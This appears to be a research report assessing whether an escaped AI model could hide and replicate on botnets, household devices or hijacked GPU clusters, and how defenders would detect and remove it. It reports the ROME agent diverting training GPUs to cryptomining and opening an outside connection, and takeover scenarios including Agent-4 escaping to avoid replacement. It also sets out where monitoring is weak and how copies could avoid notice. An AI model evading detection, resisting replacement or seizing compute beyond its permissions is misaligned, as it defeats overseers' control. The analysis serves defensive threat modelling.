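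Cutting off control might work less well against a hidden AI system than against an ordinary botnet, which can do little new without its operator. A model that ran entirely on captured devices would have no outside operator, and it might be able to repair its own software in a way that Sality's operator could not. Defenders would then have to clean the devices or, if the devices shared one model, break the connections between them. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested would be easier to stop because most of its copies depended on a few machines with GPUs.

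### How investigators found them

Most of these botnets drew attention because of how their operators used them. Mirai flooded well-known websites with traffic and kept Krebs on Security offline for almost four days. Kimwolf's devices contacted one of its control domains so often that in late October 2025 the domain overtook Google in Cloudflare's worldwide popularity ranking. Over three days in November, Kimwolf's operators issued 1.7 billion attack commands, which XLab thought might have been purely for show.

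A botnet can also attract attention through the way it makes money. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that three security firms linked Popa's two million devices to NetNut, a commercial service that rented out home connections. Customers mostly used these connections for abusive traffic such as advertising fraud and attempts to take over accounts. The FBI seized hundreds of related domains about two weeks after the firms published their findings.

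An AI system whose only goal was to survive would not need to attack websites or rent out connections, so it could go unnoticed for longer than Mirai or Kimwolf did. Known botnets can't be used to estimate how much longer, because a large botnet that did nothing might never have been found.

Such a network would be of little use to a system that needed to earn money, break into new machines or otherwise act in the world. These activities produce traffic that victims or security companies can study. Even so, removal was slow after discovery. XLab was studying Kimwolf by late October 2025, but the court-authorised operation against it came almost five months later.

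### Small programs and large models

The software in these botnets is small and can work with few messages. In ten days, Stone-Gross and colleagues recorded 69 GB of traffic from all of Torpig's machines, or less than 0.4 MB per machine. A device holding part of a model the size of GPT-3 would have to pass on about that much data for every sixteen tokens.

Copying a model to each device would be a far bigger task than spreading ordinary malware. If a botnet's program took up 1 MB, a figure invented for illustration, one server with a 10 Gbit/s link could send it to two million devices in about 27 minutes. Sending each of them a 15 GB model would take the same server 278 days. Many servers, or the devices themselves, could share the work, but they would still have to send 30 million GB in total.

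Some botnets carry a lot of data. Kimwolf and Popa relayed other people's traffic through home connections, and many owners apparently didn't notice. Relaying needs a good connection but very little memory or computation, so it shows that strangers' bandwidth is available, but not that their hardware could run a model. Botnets that mine cryptocurrency are more like an AI system because they need the victims' processors.

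### Two million devices as one computer

If each of the two million television boxes in a botnet the size of Kimwolf has 2 GB of memory, the total is 4,000 TB. On paper, that is enough for 2,000 copies of a 2 TB model, and about as much memory as nearly 2,000 of the latest eight-chip AI servers have.

If the operating system and the owner's programs leave 0.5 GB free on each device, the total falls to 1,000 TB. Many devices are also switched off at any given time, and XLab notes that Kimwolf's devices were spread over many time zones. If 27 per cent are online at once, as with Torpig, about 540,000 devices are available with 270 TB between them, which is still enough for 135 copies of the model.

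Each copy would need 4,000 devices. Like the 4,000 home routers in the earlier table, they would take at least 200 seconds per token, or about 23 days for a text of 10,000 tokens. If each copy worked on its own text, the botnet would produce about 0.7 tokens a second in total. Volunteers running BLOOM, a much smaller model, got 0.83 tokens a second from 14 machines.

Devices would also keep dropping out of the group. If they stayed for 27 days on average, as Torpig's may have done, a group of 4,000 would lose one about every ten minutes, or one for every three tokens generated. At Conficker's lower loss rate, it would lose one every 4.7 hours, or after about 84 tokens. Neither figure includes devices that owners switch off for the night. Keeping spare devices to cover these losses would further reduce the number of copies.

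For a model of this size, one data-centre server is therefore more useful to a hidden system than two million television boxes, even though the boxes have far more total memory.

The result is less reassuring for small models. A 15 GB model would need only 30 of the same devices, so the 540,000 online could hold 18,000 copies. Generating a 10,000-token text would take just over four hours from network delay alone, and slow processors would add to that, as they probably did in Zhou and Freeman's test. Devices stay in the botnet for an average of 27 days, so a group of 30 would lose one about every 22 hours and could finish many texts without interruption.

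A botnet as large as Kimwolf could hold thousands of slow copies of a small model, if the model could get and keep that many devices. Kimwolf's human operators had to find a weakness that millions of devices shared and respond to each takedown within days. None of the small models in the 2026 experiments came close to that, and a group of devices that needs hours to write one text would be slow to respond when defenders acted.

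## What does cryptomining malware show about stolen computation?

Cryptomining malware uses other people's processors to earn cryptocurrency for whoever installed it. It is the closest precedent for running heavy computation on machines without their owners' consent, and some mining operations have lasted more than four years. But mining divides into small independent tasks that suit many weak computers. Running a large model does not, so a botnet that mines profitably may be a poor host for an AI system. A stolen server with data-centre GPUs, however, can run a mid-sized model by itself.

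### What mining malware has earned

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin pay people for computation that keeps their transaction records secure. A miner's computer tries one number after another until it finds one that solves the current puzzle, and the first miner to succeed receives new coins. A home computer alone would hardly ever win, so most miners join a pool, which divides the work and splits the rewards in proportion to the computing power each member contributes.

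Ordinary computers can no longer mine Bitcoin profitably, because specialised chips do it far faster. Criminals mostly switched to Monero, a currency launched in 2014. Mining Monero requires memory as well as processing power, which makes specialised chips less useful, and its payments are hard to trace.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, measured how much this business earned. They gathered about 4.5 million malware files from 2007 to 2019 and identified just over a million miners and another 213,000 supporting programs. They inspected the files and ran them in isolation to extract the addresses of the wallets that received the coins. Many mining pools publish their payments, so they could look up what those wallets had been paid. They also grouped files that shared a wallet or other infrastructure into campaigns.

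By April 2019, 2,235 malware campaigns had earned about 741,000 Monero coins, worth roughly $58 million and equal to 4.37 per cent of all Monero in circulation. The true total is probably higher, because some mining pools don't disclose payments. At one such pool, malware was using nearly 5,000 email addresses to collect its earnings.

Dollar earnings are only a rough guide to how much computation the malware did, because the price of Monero varied so much. One of the ten largest campaigns mined about 60,000 coins worth $8 million. Another mined about 42,000 coins, worth only $323,000 when the pools paid them out.

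Ten campaigns earned 60 per cent of the coins, and the largest earned 22 per cent, worth about $20 million. About 90 per cent of the campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each, or less than $5,400 at the study's average price.

The campaigns that lasted longest also earned the most, partly because they had more time to mine. Of the 15 that earned more than 10,000 coins, eight ran for about four years. About 70 per cent of those earning fewer than 100 coins stopped within a year. An operator can replace infected machines many times during a campaign, so these figures do not show how long any one machine kept mining.

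Many campaigns ended when Monero changed its mining puzzle, which it did periodically to discourage specialised chips. Each change forced miners to update their software. After the change of April 2018, 28 per cent of the campaigns remained active, falling to 11 per cent after the next one in October and 3.5 per cent after a third in March 2019. Monero's falling price during 2018 may also have driven out some operators, and the last figure may miss campaigns that were slow to update. Some of the abandoned machines probably kept mining with outdated software, using their owners' electricity and earning nothing. Defenders could not stop a hidden AI system this way, because a model running on stolen hardware does not depend on rules that other people can change.

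### Half a million machines for $8,500 a day

Smominru, a botnet that mined Monero on Windows computers, is a useful case because investigators estimated both its size and its earnings. According to Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, it had more than 526,000 infected machines in early 2018, most of them probably servers. It had mined about 8,900 coins, worth around $3 million, and was mining about 24 more a day, worth $8,500.

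That comes to about 1.6 cents per machine per day. Even if the investigators' count was seven times too high, as the count of IP addresses was for Torpig, each machine would have earned only about 11 cents a day. Smominru was profitable because it used half a million machines and its operators paid for neither the computers nor the electricity.

Smominru was also hard to stop. Proofpoint asked the mining pool to ban the operators' wallet, and the pool did so several days later. The operators registered new domains, switched to a new wallet at the same pool, and recovered two-thirds of their earlier mining speed.

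The mining malware Smominru was still spreading in September 2019, more than two years after Proofpoint began tracking it. Schick (2019) reports that a quarter of the victims in one investigation were infected more than once, which suggests they had not fixed the weakness that let it in. Ordinary mining malware therefore already reinfects cleaned machines, which Guan and colleagues warned their AI worm could do.

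### Why mining suits weak machines and a large model does not

In mining, every guess is independent of every other, so no machine has to wait for another to finish. The speeds of all the machines add up:

total mining speed = speed of machine 1 + speed of machine 2 + …

When devices take turns to run parts of a language model, the times add up instead:

time per token = time on device 1 + time on device 2 + …

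Adding a machine to a mining botnet always helps, even if the machine is slow. When a language model is split across a chain of devices, each added device supplies memory but also makes every token take longer.

| | Mining Monero | A large model split over many devices | A mid-sized model on one GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | About 2 GB per machine at full speed, less in a slower mode | 2 TB in total for a trillion weights at 16 bits | Roughly 15 to 120 GB for the weights |
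| Data moved | Short messages with tasks and results | The whole model once, then a result from device to device for every token | The whole model once, then only text |
| Effect of losing a machine | The others carry on | The whole group stops unless a spare holds the same weights | That copy stops, but others carry on |
| Value of a slow machine | Small but positive | Often negative, because the others wait for it | It slows only its own copy |

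One slow device can greatly reduce the output of a group that works on many texts at once. The 500 devices in the earlier example could write up to 20 tokens a second in total. If one of them needed half a second of calculation per token and handled the texts one at a time, the whole group could write at most two tokens a second. The group could reduce the problem by moving some of that device's weights, but another device would have to hold them. In a mining botnet, the same slow device would add a little to the total.

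Losing machines also disrupts mining much less than it would disrupt running a large model. Smominru kept two-thirds of its mining speed after the pool's ban. If its 526,000 machines had each had 4 GB of memory to spare, they could instead have formed 1,052 groups of 500, each running a 2 TB model. Losing a third of the machines at random would then have stopped practically every group, because each would have lost at least one member.

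The surviving machines could form roughly 650 complete groups, since each piece of the model would still exist on about 700 of them. But something would have to find out which machines were left and match up their pieces, whereas a surviving mining machine needs only an address to send its results to. Any text in progress might also have to start again.

Mining income therefore overstates what an AI system could do with the same computers. One operator can put half a million strangers' processors to work, but the income from mining is little evidence of whether those processors could work together. An AI system in control of such a botnet might do better to mine with it and spend the proceeds on rented servers, though the model would then no longer be hiding on the infected machines.

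### Stolen AI hardware

Criminals have already hijacked machines much better suited to running a model. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attacks on Ray, an open-source program that many organisations use to spread AI work over a cluster of computers. Ray's developers intended it for closed, trusted networks, but many users leave their clusters open to the internet. Oligo Security, which published the research, reported the first such campaign in March 2024. The attackers had used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords and copy data.

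At that time Oligo had seen only a few thousand exposed Ray servers, but by November 2025 it counted more than 200,000. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised.

In the second campaign, the attackers mainly took computing time. They looked for clusters with A100s, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs that rent for $3 to $4 an hour. They also stole database passwords and started using some of the captured machines to flood other servers with traffic.

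One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. At the prices Lumelsky and Elbaz give, $3 million would rent only about 100 A100 GPUs for a year, so most of the machines probably had ordinary processors.

Even so, at its early-2018 rate, Smominru earned about $3.1 million a year from half a million infected computers, which would just about have covered the rent for this one cluster.

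The break-ins also exposed AI models. Some compromised machines held proprietary weights, and one server had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not show that anyone copied these files. But intruders who broke in to use the processors could also have copied the weights, and a company that did not detect the break-in would not know that its model had leaked.

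It is less clear how long the attackers held these machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the second campaign may have started in September 2024, about 14 months before they reported it, but this does not mean that the attackers controlled any one server for that long. The only duration they give for a single intrusion is 22 hours, which is how long one remote connection had been open.

Oligo's researchers discovered the campaign after they noticed Ray in some of their customers' systems and decided to look into it again. Those customers were not among the victims. Oligo reported the attackers to GitLab, a code-hosting site they were using to distribute their software, and GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub, another code-hosting site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours.

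These clusters weaken the argument based on household devices, because a single data-centre GPU was enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's tests. Several GPUs in the same cluster could together run a much larger model.

Air and colleagues thought the main bottleneck would be finding GPU servers that were both reachable and vulnerable. The ShadowRay figures suggest that some exist but don't show how many. If 1 per cent of the 200,000 exposed Ray servers met both conditions and had a suitable GPU, there would be 2,000. A population that started with one copy and doubled every week would occupy them all in about 11 weeks. The 1 per cent is invented for illustration, and the true share could be much lower.

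A model on one of these servers would also have competition, because the exposure that let it in would let in other intruders. Several criminal groups were fighting over the same clusters, and their software automatically shut down rival miners and other programs that used a lot of processor time, sometimes including the owner's own work. That software could also shut down a language model that kept the processor busy, even if the intruders didn't know what it was.

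Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the attackers had used a language model to write some of their code. The campaign shows that outsiders can take over machines capable of hosting such a model, but the attackers ran mining software on the stolen hardware, so it is not a case of a model persisting covertly.

### An agent that began mining during training

In one case, an AI agent itself took the computing time. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. ROME could run code only inside an isolated environment that was supposed to limit what it could access.

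Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and they found from the logs that the agent had initiated the actions behind it.

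ROME diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it connected to an outside computer in a way that can give someone there remote access despite a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The task instructions did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, which implies that they served another aim. But mining seems unlikely to have helped ROME score better on its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the trigger is unclear and suggests that the training data may have included material about mining. If so, ROME may have been repeating a pattern from that data rather than trying to acquire money.

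The incident has little bearing on whether a model could survive elsewhere, because ROME used hardware its developer had already provided, and the team does not report that ROME copied its weights. The account gives no figure for how long ROME mined or how much it earned. But the incident is a real example of an agent misusing its developer's own computers, which is the case that file sizes and upload speeds do least to prevent. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers responded by tightening the restrictions on ROME and improving its training.

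ROME's outside connection was also not an escape, because connecting to another computer is different from running a copy on it. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that agents using Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, cautioned in the same article that incidents in China might not become public. The ROME case became public because the team described it in a section on training data in its technical report.

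## Would the traffic and the computation be noticed?

A hidden AI system would leave traces on almost any machine it used, because copying a model involves transferring a large file and running one uses processing power and electricity. These traces help defenders only if someone notices them, understands them and can act on them. Hardly anyone would be looking for them on home machines, where they could be conspicuous. People do monitor data centres that run AI, but much of the activity would seem normal there.

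### What gets recorded, and by whom

Internet providers and many companies keep flow records, each of which summarises the traffic between two machines over one connection. The basic record gives both addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets (the small units in which networks carry data). It does not include the content of the traffic.

Some networks record more. CESNET, which runs the Czech national research network, used software that also records the size, time and direction of the first 30 data-carrying packets in each flow, the first 100 bytes sent each way, and the server's name if the connection reveals it.

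Encryption hides a file's contents but little else. The network still needs an address to deliver each packet, and a 119 GB file is still about 119 GB after encryption. Regular patterns in the traffic also remain visible. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the packets in encrypted cryptomining traffic were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10 per cent in ordinary traffic.

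On busy links, routers often examine only a sample of the packets, perhaps one in a thousand, and operators estimate totals from it. Large transfers are still easy to see. A 119 GB file takes about 80 million full-sized packets, so about 80,000 would be sampled, and operators could estimate the file's size to within about 1 per cent. But a connection of only 100 packets would go unrecorded nine times out of ten. One mining program in Shi and colleagues' data exchanged about 22 packets a minute. The sample would include about 32 of those a day, enough to show that two machines keep communicating but too few to show the timing of their messages.

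Other records show what a machine is doing rather than what it sends.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it could show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Internet providers, companies, cloud firms | A large transfer and the two addresses | The content and the program responsible |
| Endpoint software, which logs activity on each computer | Company security teams | An unfamiliar program loading a model | Devices that cannot run the software |
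| GPU utilisation | The server's owner or cloud firm | Chips at work when nobody has scheduled a job | Whether the job is legitimate |
| Cloud bill | The account holder | Rented machines that nobody ordered | Stolen time on machines already running |
| Power and heat | Households, data-centre operators | A graphics card working all night | Small devices that draw a few watts |

A cloud bill can be a strong sign of unauthorized computation. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, so eight cost roughly $20,000 a month. If an intruder orders them on a stolen account, the account holder has good reason to investigate. But the bill stays the same if the intruder uses GPUs that the victim already rents around the clock.

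Power draw is also a more useful signal on some machines than on others. A gaming graphics card drawing 250 watts day and night uses 180 kilowatt-hours a month, about a fifth of an average American home's consumption, and its fan would run the whole time. A television box drawing five extra watts would add less than 4 kilowatt-hours a month. Heat is a poor signal for a network of many devices that take turns running one model, because each device is idle most of the time. It is a much better signal for a single machine that runs a model constantly.

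### One copy against a household's normal traffic

The average American cable household uploaded 58.2 GB a month in the second quarter of 2026, and the average fibre household uploaded 94.1 GB, according to OpenVault (2026), a company that analyses traffic from millions of broadband subscribers. The typical household probably uploads less, because heavy users raise the average. For uploads and downloads together, the cable average was 711 GB and the median was 482.3 GB. If the same ratio held for uploads alone, the median cable household would upload about 40 GB a month.

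The table shows how long average households take to move as much data as one copy of a model.

| Model file | Sent from a cable home | Sent from a fibre home | Received by a cable home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GB | 8 days of normal uploads | 5 days | 17 hours of normal downloads |
| 119 GB | 2 months | 1.3 months | 5.5 days |
| 2 TB | 34 months | 21 months | 3 months |

A home that sends a large model stands out much more than one that receives it. A cable household that received a 2 TB file on top of its average traffic would use about 2.7 TB that month, which is high, but 5.9 per cent of cable households already use more than 2 TB. A household that sent the same file would upload as much data as it ordinarily does in nearly three years.

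A home that continuously uploaded copies would be even more conspicuous. In the earlier example, each running copy of Kimi K3 uploaded constantly at 20 Mbit/s, which is about 6.5 TB a month, more than 110 times the cable average. Only 0.23 per cent of cable households use more than 5 TB a month in both directions combined.

Smaller transfers would be hard to pick out. A 15 GB upload could be a family backing up its videos. In the scattered-storage example, each of 100,000 devices moves 80 MB a day to replace lost pieces, which adds at most 2.4 GB to a home's monthly uploads. Volume alone would probably not reveal such a network, although records might show that each device kept exchanging data with many unrelated homes.

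Ordinary uploads are also growing. OpenVault found that average upload volume on cable had risen by 19.2 per cent in a year, a rate that would double it in about four years. OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) attributes a quarter of uploads on the fastest plans to AI services that synchronise files with the cloud. A 2 TB transfer will still stand out for years, but a 119 GB transfer may not.

Faster connections also reduce the upload time that limits moving models between homes. The average cable plan now offers uploads at 47.3 Mbit/s, which would cut the time to send Kimi K3 from about seven days to three. OpenVault's *1Q26 data shows 87.4% delta as fiber upstream average tops 100 GB* (2026) gives an average upload speed of 556 Mbit/s for fibre, enough to send the same file in just over six hours. The transfer would be just as large in the provider's records, but defenders would have much less time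 to interrupt it.

### How well detectors find mining

Cryptomining is the best-studied example of unwanted computation that can be detected from network traffic. Software can learn to recognise the regular exchange between a miner and its pool without reading the messages.

Shi and colleagues tested their detector on six hours of encrypted traffic from a university campus, in which 150 of the 28,074 flows came from mining. At its more sensitive setting, the detector caught 132 of the mining flows, or 88 per cent. It also flagged 3.85 per cent of the ordinary flows, about 1,075 in all, so there were about eight false alarms for every correct one. In an earlier test on data with roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, their best model found 99 per cent of the mining, and 99 per cent of its alarms were correct.

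The researchers then added a second check, in which the system contacted each suspicious address as a miner would and looked for a mining pool's characteristic reply. This removed all the false alarms. Defenders could not easily do the same for a hidden AI system, because it has no public pool that answers anyone who asks to join.

Koumar, Plný and Čejka tested a method of detecting cryptocurrency mining in *Enhancing DeCrypto* (2023). It uses only the timing and size of flows, which suits large networks better. They used about 3.1 million flows recorded on CESNET's network between December 2021 and March 2022, according to the dataset's page, *CESNET-MINER22* (2022). With 15 minutes of traffic, their detector found 89 per cent of the mining, and 95 per cent of its alarms were correct.

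That second figure depends heavily on how common mining was in the test. Together with the reported accuracy of 95.2 per cent, it implies that mining made up nearly a third of the cases and that about 2 per cent of the ordinary cases raised an alarm. On a network where mining was rare, most of the alarms would be false.

These methods might partly carry over to language models, because devices sharing one model should exchange messages in their own regular pattern, but neither study tested this. A model that fits on one server sends no such messages, and its traffic would depend on what it was doing. The best network evidence of such a copy is probably the transfer of its weights to the server.

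### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare enough:

false alarms per real case found = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p*)

Here *p* is the share of households with an infection, *f* is the share of clean households that trigger an alarm, and *s* is the share of infected households that the detector finds.

Suppose one household in 10,000 is infected, and the detector flags every infected household but also 0.1 per cent of the others. Among a million households, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real infections.

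An error rate of 0.1 per cent is also far lower than the rates in the mining studies. If Shi and colleagues' first-stage rates applied to households, there would be more than 400 false alarms for each real case. The true figure could be higher, because those rates are per flow and a household produces thousands of flows a day.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the detector in the example ran once a day and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 3 per cent of clean households within a month, or nearly 300 clean households for every infected one. In practice, the same unusual households would probably trigger it repeatedly, and the provider could learn to ignore them.

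Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) reports an accuracy of more than 99 per cent for a system that detects unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. If one household in 10,000 were infected, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

The same arithmetic makes a large hidden network easier to find than a small one. If one household in 1,000 were infected, the detector in the example would raise only one false alarm for each real case. Infected households would also have something in common, such as contact with one another or with the same server, while most false alarms would be unrelated. An investigator who compared alarms could therefore identify the real cases much more easily than one who checked them one at a time. With only a few dozen copies scattered over the world, investigators would have little to compare.

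### Where monitoring is weak

Air and colleagues list the signals that a self-copying model produces: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs that serve a model, and network scanning. They did not measure how often a security team would spot these signals. They also explain why detection is hard in practice. Their agents transferred the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a fixed description of one copy might not match the next. Large transfers and model servers are also routine on AI infrastructure, and new copies can appear faster than a security team can find and remove the old ones.

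The point about routine transfers matters most for the machines that could run a capable model. A program that loads billions of weights would be bizarre on a television box but is normal on a company's AI cluster, where a 119 GB download from Hugging Face looks like an engineer trying out a new model. To tell the difference, the company needs to know which models its staff are supposed to be running, and a busy research group may not keep a list.

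Air and colleagues compared the time needed to make a copy with the median time companies took to detect an intruder, using a 2024 figure of ten days. In the cases that Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). For espionage, the median was 122 days.

With enough suitable targets, a copy would start about 20 successors in 14 days at the rate in the earlier example, which was based on Palisade's tests. Even at a rate of one successor every five days, it would start nearly three in that time.

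Mandiant's figures may make a hidden AI system seem harder to detect than it would be. A spy can read email for months using almost no computing power, whereas a model that runs constantly occupies expensive hardware that the owner may want back. But the figures may also make detection seem easier than it is, because they cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found and thought serious enough to investigate. They also come from organisations, and most households have no security team.

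Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) links the longer dwell times to intruders on edge devices, such as routers, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. These devices usually lack the endpoint software that companies install on laptops and servers. Intruders using the malicious program BRICKSTORM went unnoticed on such devices for nearly 400 days. An edge device could hold only a small agent program, like most of the copies in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

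Household devices are also poorly monitored. The owner of a security camera has no practical way to see which programs it is running, and its maker may have stopped supporting it. The internet provider can see the camera's traffic but usually can't tell which device in the home produced it.

### What decoy AI servers have recorded

Researchers have begun setting up decoys, called honeypots, that imitate exposed AI servers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so every visitor is a scanner, a researcher or an intruder.

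In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys for 84 days between June and September 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that people use Ollama on anything from a developer's laptop to a rented cloud machine. Elzer and colleagues cite one count of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet and another of 152,137 seen over about a year. The second count may include some machines more than once, as botnet counts may.

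The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79 per cent of the requests were only queries about which software or models the server had. Most requests to use a model were trivial, such as sums or greetings, and were probably sent to test whether the model worked.

In a small part of the traffic, visitors from 45 addresses sent 3,832 requests to download a model onto a decoy. More than half used names that suggest the visitors were only testing whether the server would obey, but 501 were for models altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Other visitors tried to install cryptomining software. Some people or programs are therefore already trying to put models of their choice on strangers' servers, though these requests do not show why.

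A second experiment found a similar pattern. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 kinds of AI service on a single server for eight weeks from May to July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours. The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries, and 71 per cent of the addresses sent only one request. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that searches for passwords to cloud accounts. An intruder could use such passwords to rent GPUs at the victim's expense.

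Hammouchi and Lenzini saw no visitor that carried out a sequence of actions as an AI agent would. This is weak evidence that no such agents are active, because they used one location for a short time and, as they note, their decoy contains no real model, so a capable agent could recognise it and leave. The decoys also provide little evidence of how long an intruder would survive on a real server, since neither team let any visitor run a program.

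They do show how quickly strangers scanning the internet find an exposed AI server, which could help to reveal a hidden model. If the model's server answered requests from the internet, the same scanners would find it, and some of them belong to security researchers. These scanners would not find a model that accepted no outside requests.

### Acting on a discovery

The organisation with the best evidence of a copy is often unable to remove it. An internet provider may see that a home is uploading terabytes, but it can't examine or clean the customer's devices. It can send a warning, which the customer may take for a scam, or cut the connection, which would be drastic if the alarm were false. Only 52 per cent of the organisations in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves. The rest learned of it from others, such as the police, a security company or the intruder.

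Removing an infection can take much longer than detecting it. Computers infected with Conficker connected to defenders' servers for years, but clean-up was very slow. An active AI system would be a higher priority than an abandoned botnet. Defenders would still depend on thousands of owners, under different laws, to disconnect or repair their own machines.

Cloud companies can act much faster. They know which customer is using each server, they can switch it off remotely, and their contracts usually allow them to do so. A model that needs data-centre GPUs is therefore easier to remove than one that can run on household devices, if the cloud company recognises it. Alibaba's team could restrict ROME after a firewall alert because the agent was running on servers the team controlled. When an organisation owns its GPU servers, no cloud company can shut them down, and outsiders have to persuade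 the owner to act.

Flow records can help investigators find the other copies. If one copy sent the weights directly to the next, the record of the transfer gives both addresses, and investigators can follow the chain in each direction. To do this, they need each network along the way to cooperate and to still have its records. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which, according to Kutscher, leaves them unable to see how longer intrusions began. More than half of the espionage cases lasted longer than 90 days. If the model came from a public download site, the record shows only the site's address as the source, and thousands of legitimate users download from the same address.

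Air and colleagues write that once agents are spreading outside the infrastructure they started on, there is "no single off switch". A partial clean-up might only delay the spread briefly. Suppose 1,000 copies are running on servers in many countries and their number doubles every week. If owners remove 950 of them at once and nothing else changes, the remaining 50 become 1,000 again in a little over four weeks. To gain more than a month, defenders would also have to slow the spread, for example by repairing the flaws that let the copies in.

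## Which assumptions decide whether the scenarios work?

In the best-known scenarios, an escaped AI runs on data-centre hardware that it has hacked or rented, so the strict limits on household devices such as television boxes rule out less than they seem to. Whether the other scenarios work depends on a few assumptions, above all whether the system gains machines faster than it loses them.

### Where the scenarios put the AI

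*AI 2027* is a forecast in story form about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable models. Its authors call it their best guess and say they drew on trends, war games and expert feedback. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. These servers can run a large model at full speed.

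Other writers have extended the escape scenario. *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* is a more chaotic variant that branches off from the original in mid-2026. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several scenarios in which AIs replicate freely "over the cloud", as preparation for another version of the story. In that version, uncontrolled replication also begins in mid-2026, with systems too weak to be a major threat. A much stronger model, Agent-4, breaks out in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer model, and it doesn't try to hide its escape. Mid-2026 has now passed without a confirmed case of a model replicating in the wild.

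In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fictional AI, Sable, that does its first important thinking on 200,000 of its developer's GPUs. File sizes and home networks don't limit that stage.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) introduced the botnet scenario. Amodei starts from the July attack on Hugging Face and imagines a swarm of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that AI capabilities keep rising quickly and that developers don't get much better at controlling AI. Amodei proposes slowing the growth in capabilities so that control can catch up.

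Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen. A month later Zhou and Freeman, who work for Amodei's company, supplied some, involving small models on cheap household devices. They also suggested that such models might go on to target data-centre processors, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). If so, household devices would only have to keep a weak system running until it got into better hardware.

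### What security researchers made of the warning

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the objection most relevant to physical limits. He told Sabin that hijacked devices cost a traditional botnet's operator very little to keep, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that provides it can watch the swarm and cut it off. If the swarm uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

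The first half of this has held up, since OpenAI ended its agents' activity in July by stopping inference. But determined users can stop using a commercial model. Sabin reports that Anthropic saw malicious users switch to open-weight models when Claude's safeguards hindered them.

The second half is weaker, because attackers do not always pay for computing. Cryptomining gangs have stolen it for years, and the ShadowRay attackers stole it from clusters with data-centre GPUs. Lee is still right that a model needs far more computing than ordinary malware, so far fewer machines can run it.

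Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Evidence from botnets supports this view. Even the largest recent ones, with about two million devices each, held a tiny part of the internet and relied on weaknesses shared by particular kinds of device.

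Serious damage, however, requires much less than a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, because compromising a few widely used software providers would have global effects. Such effects have already happened by accident. In 2024, according to ABC News, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. The update did not have to spread by itself or hide from anyone. An AI system could deliberately cause such damage from a few servers, however little memory the victims' machines had.

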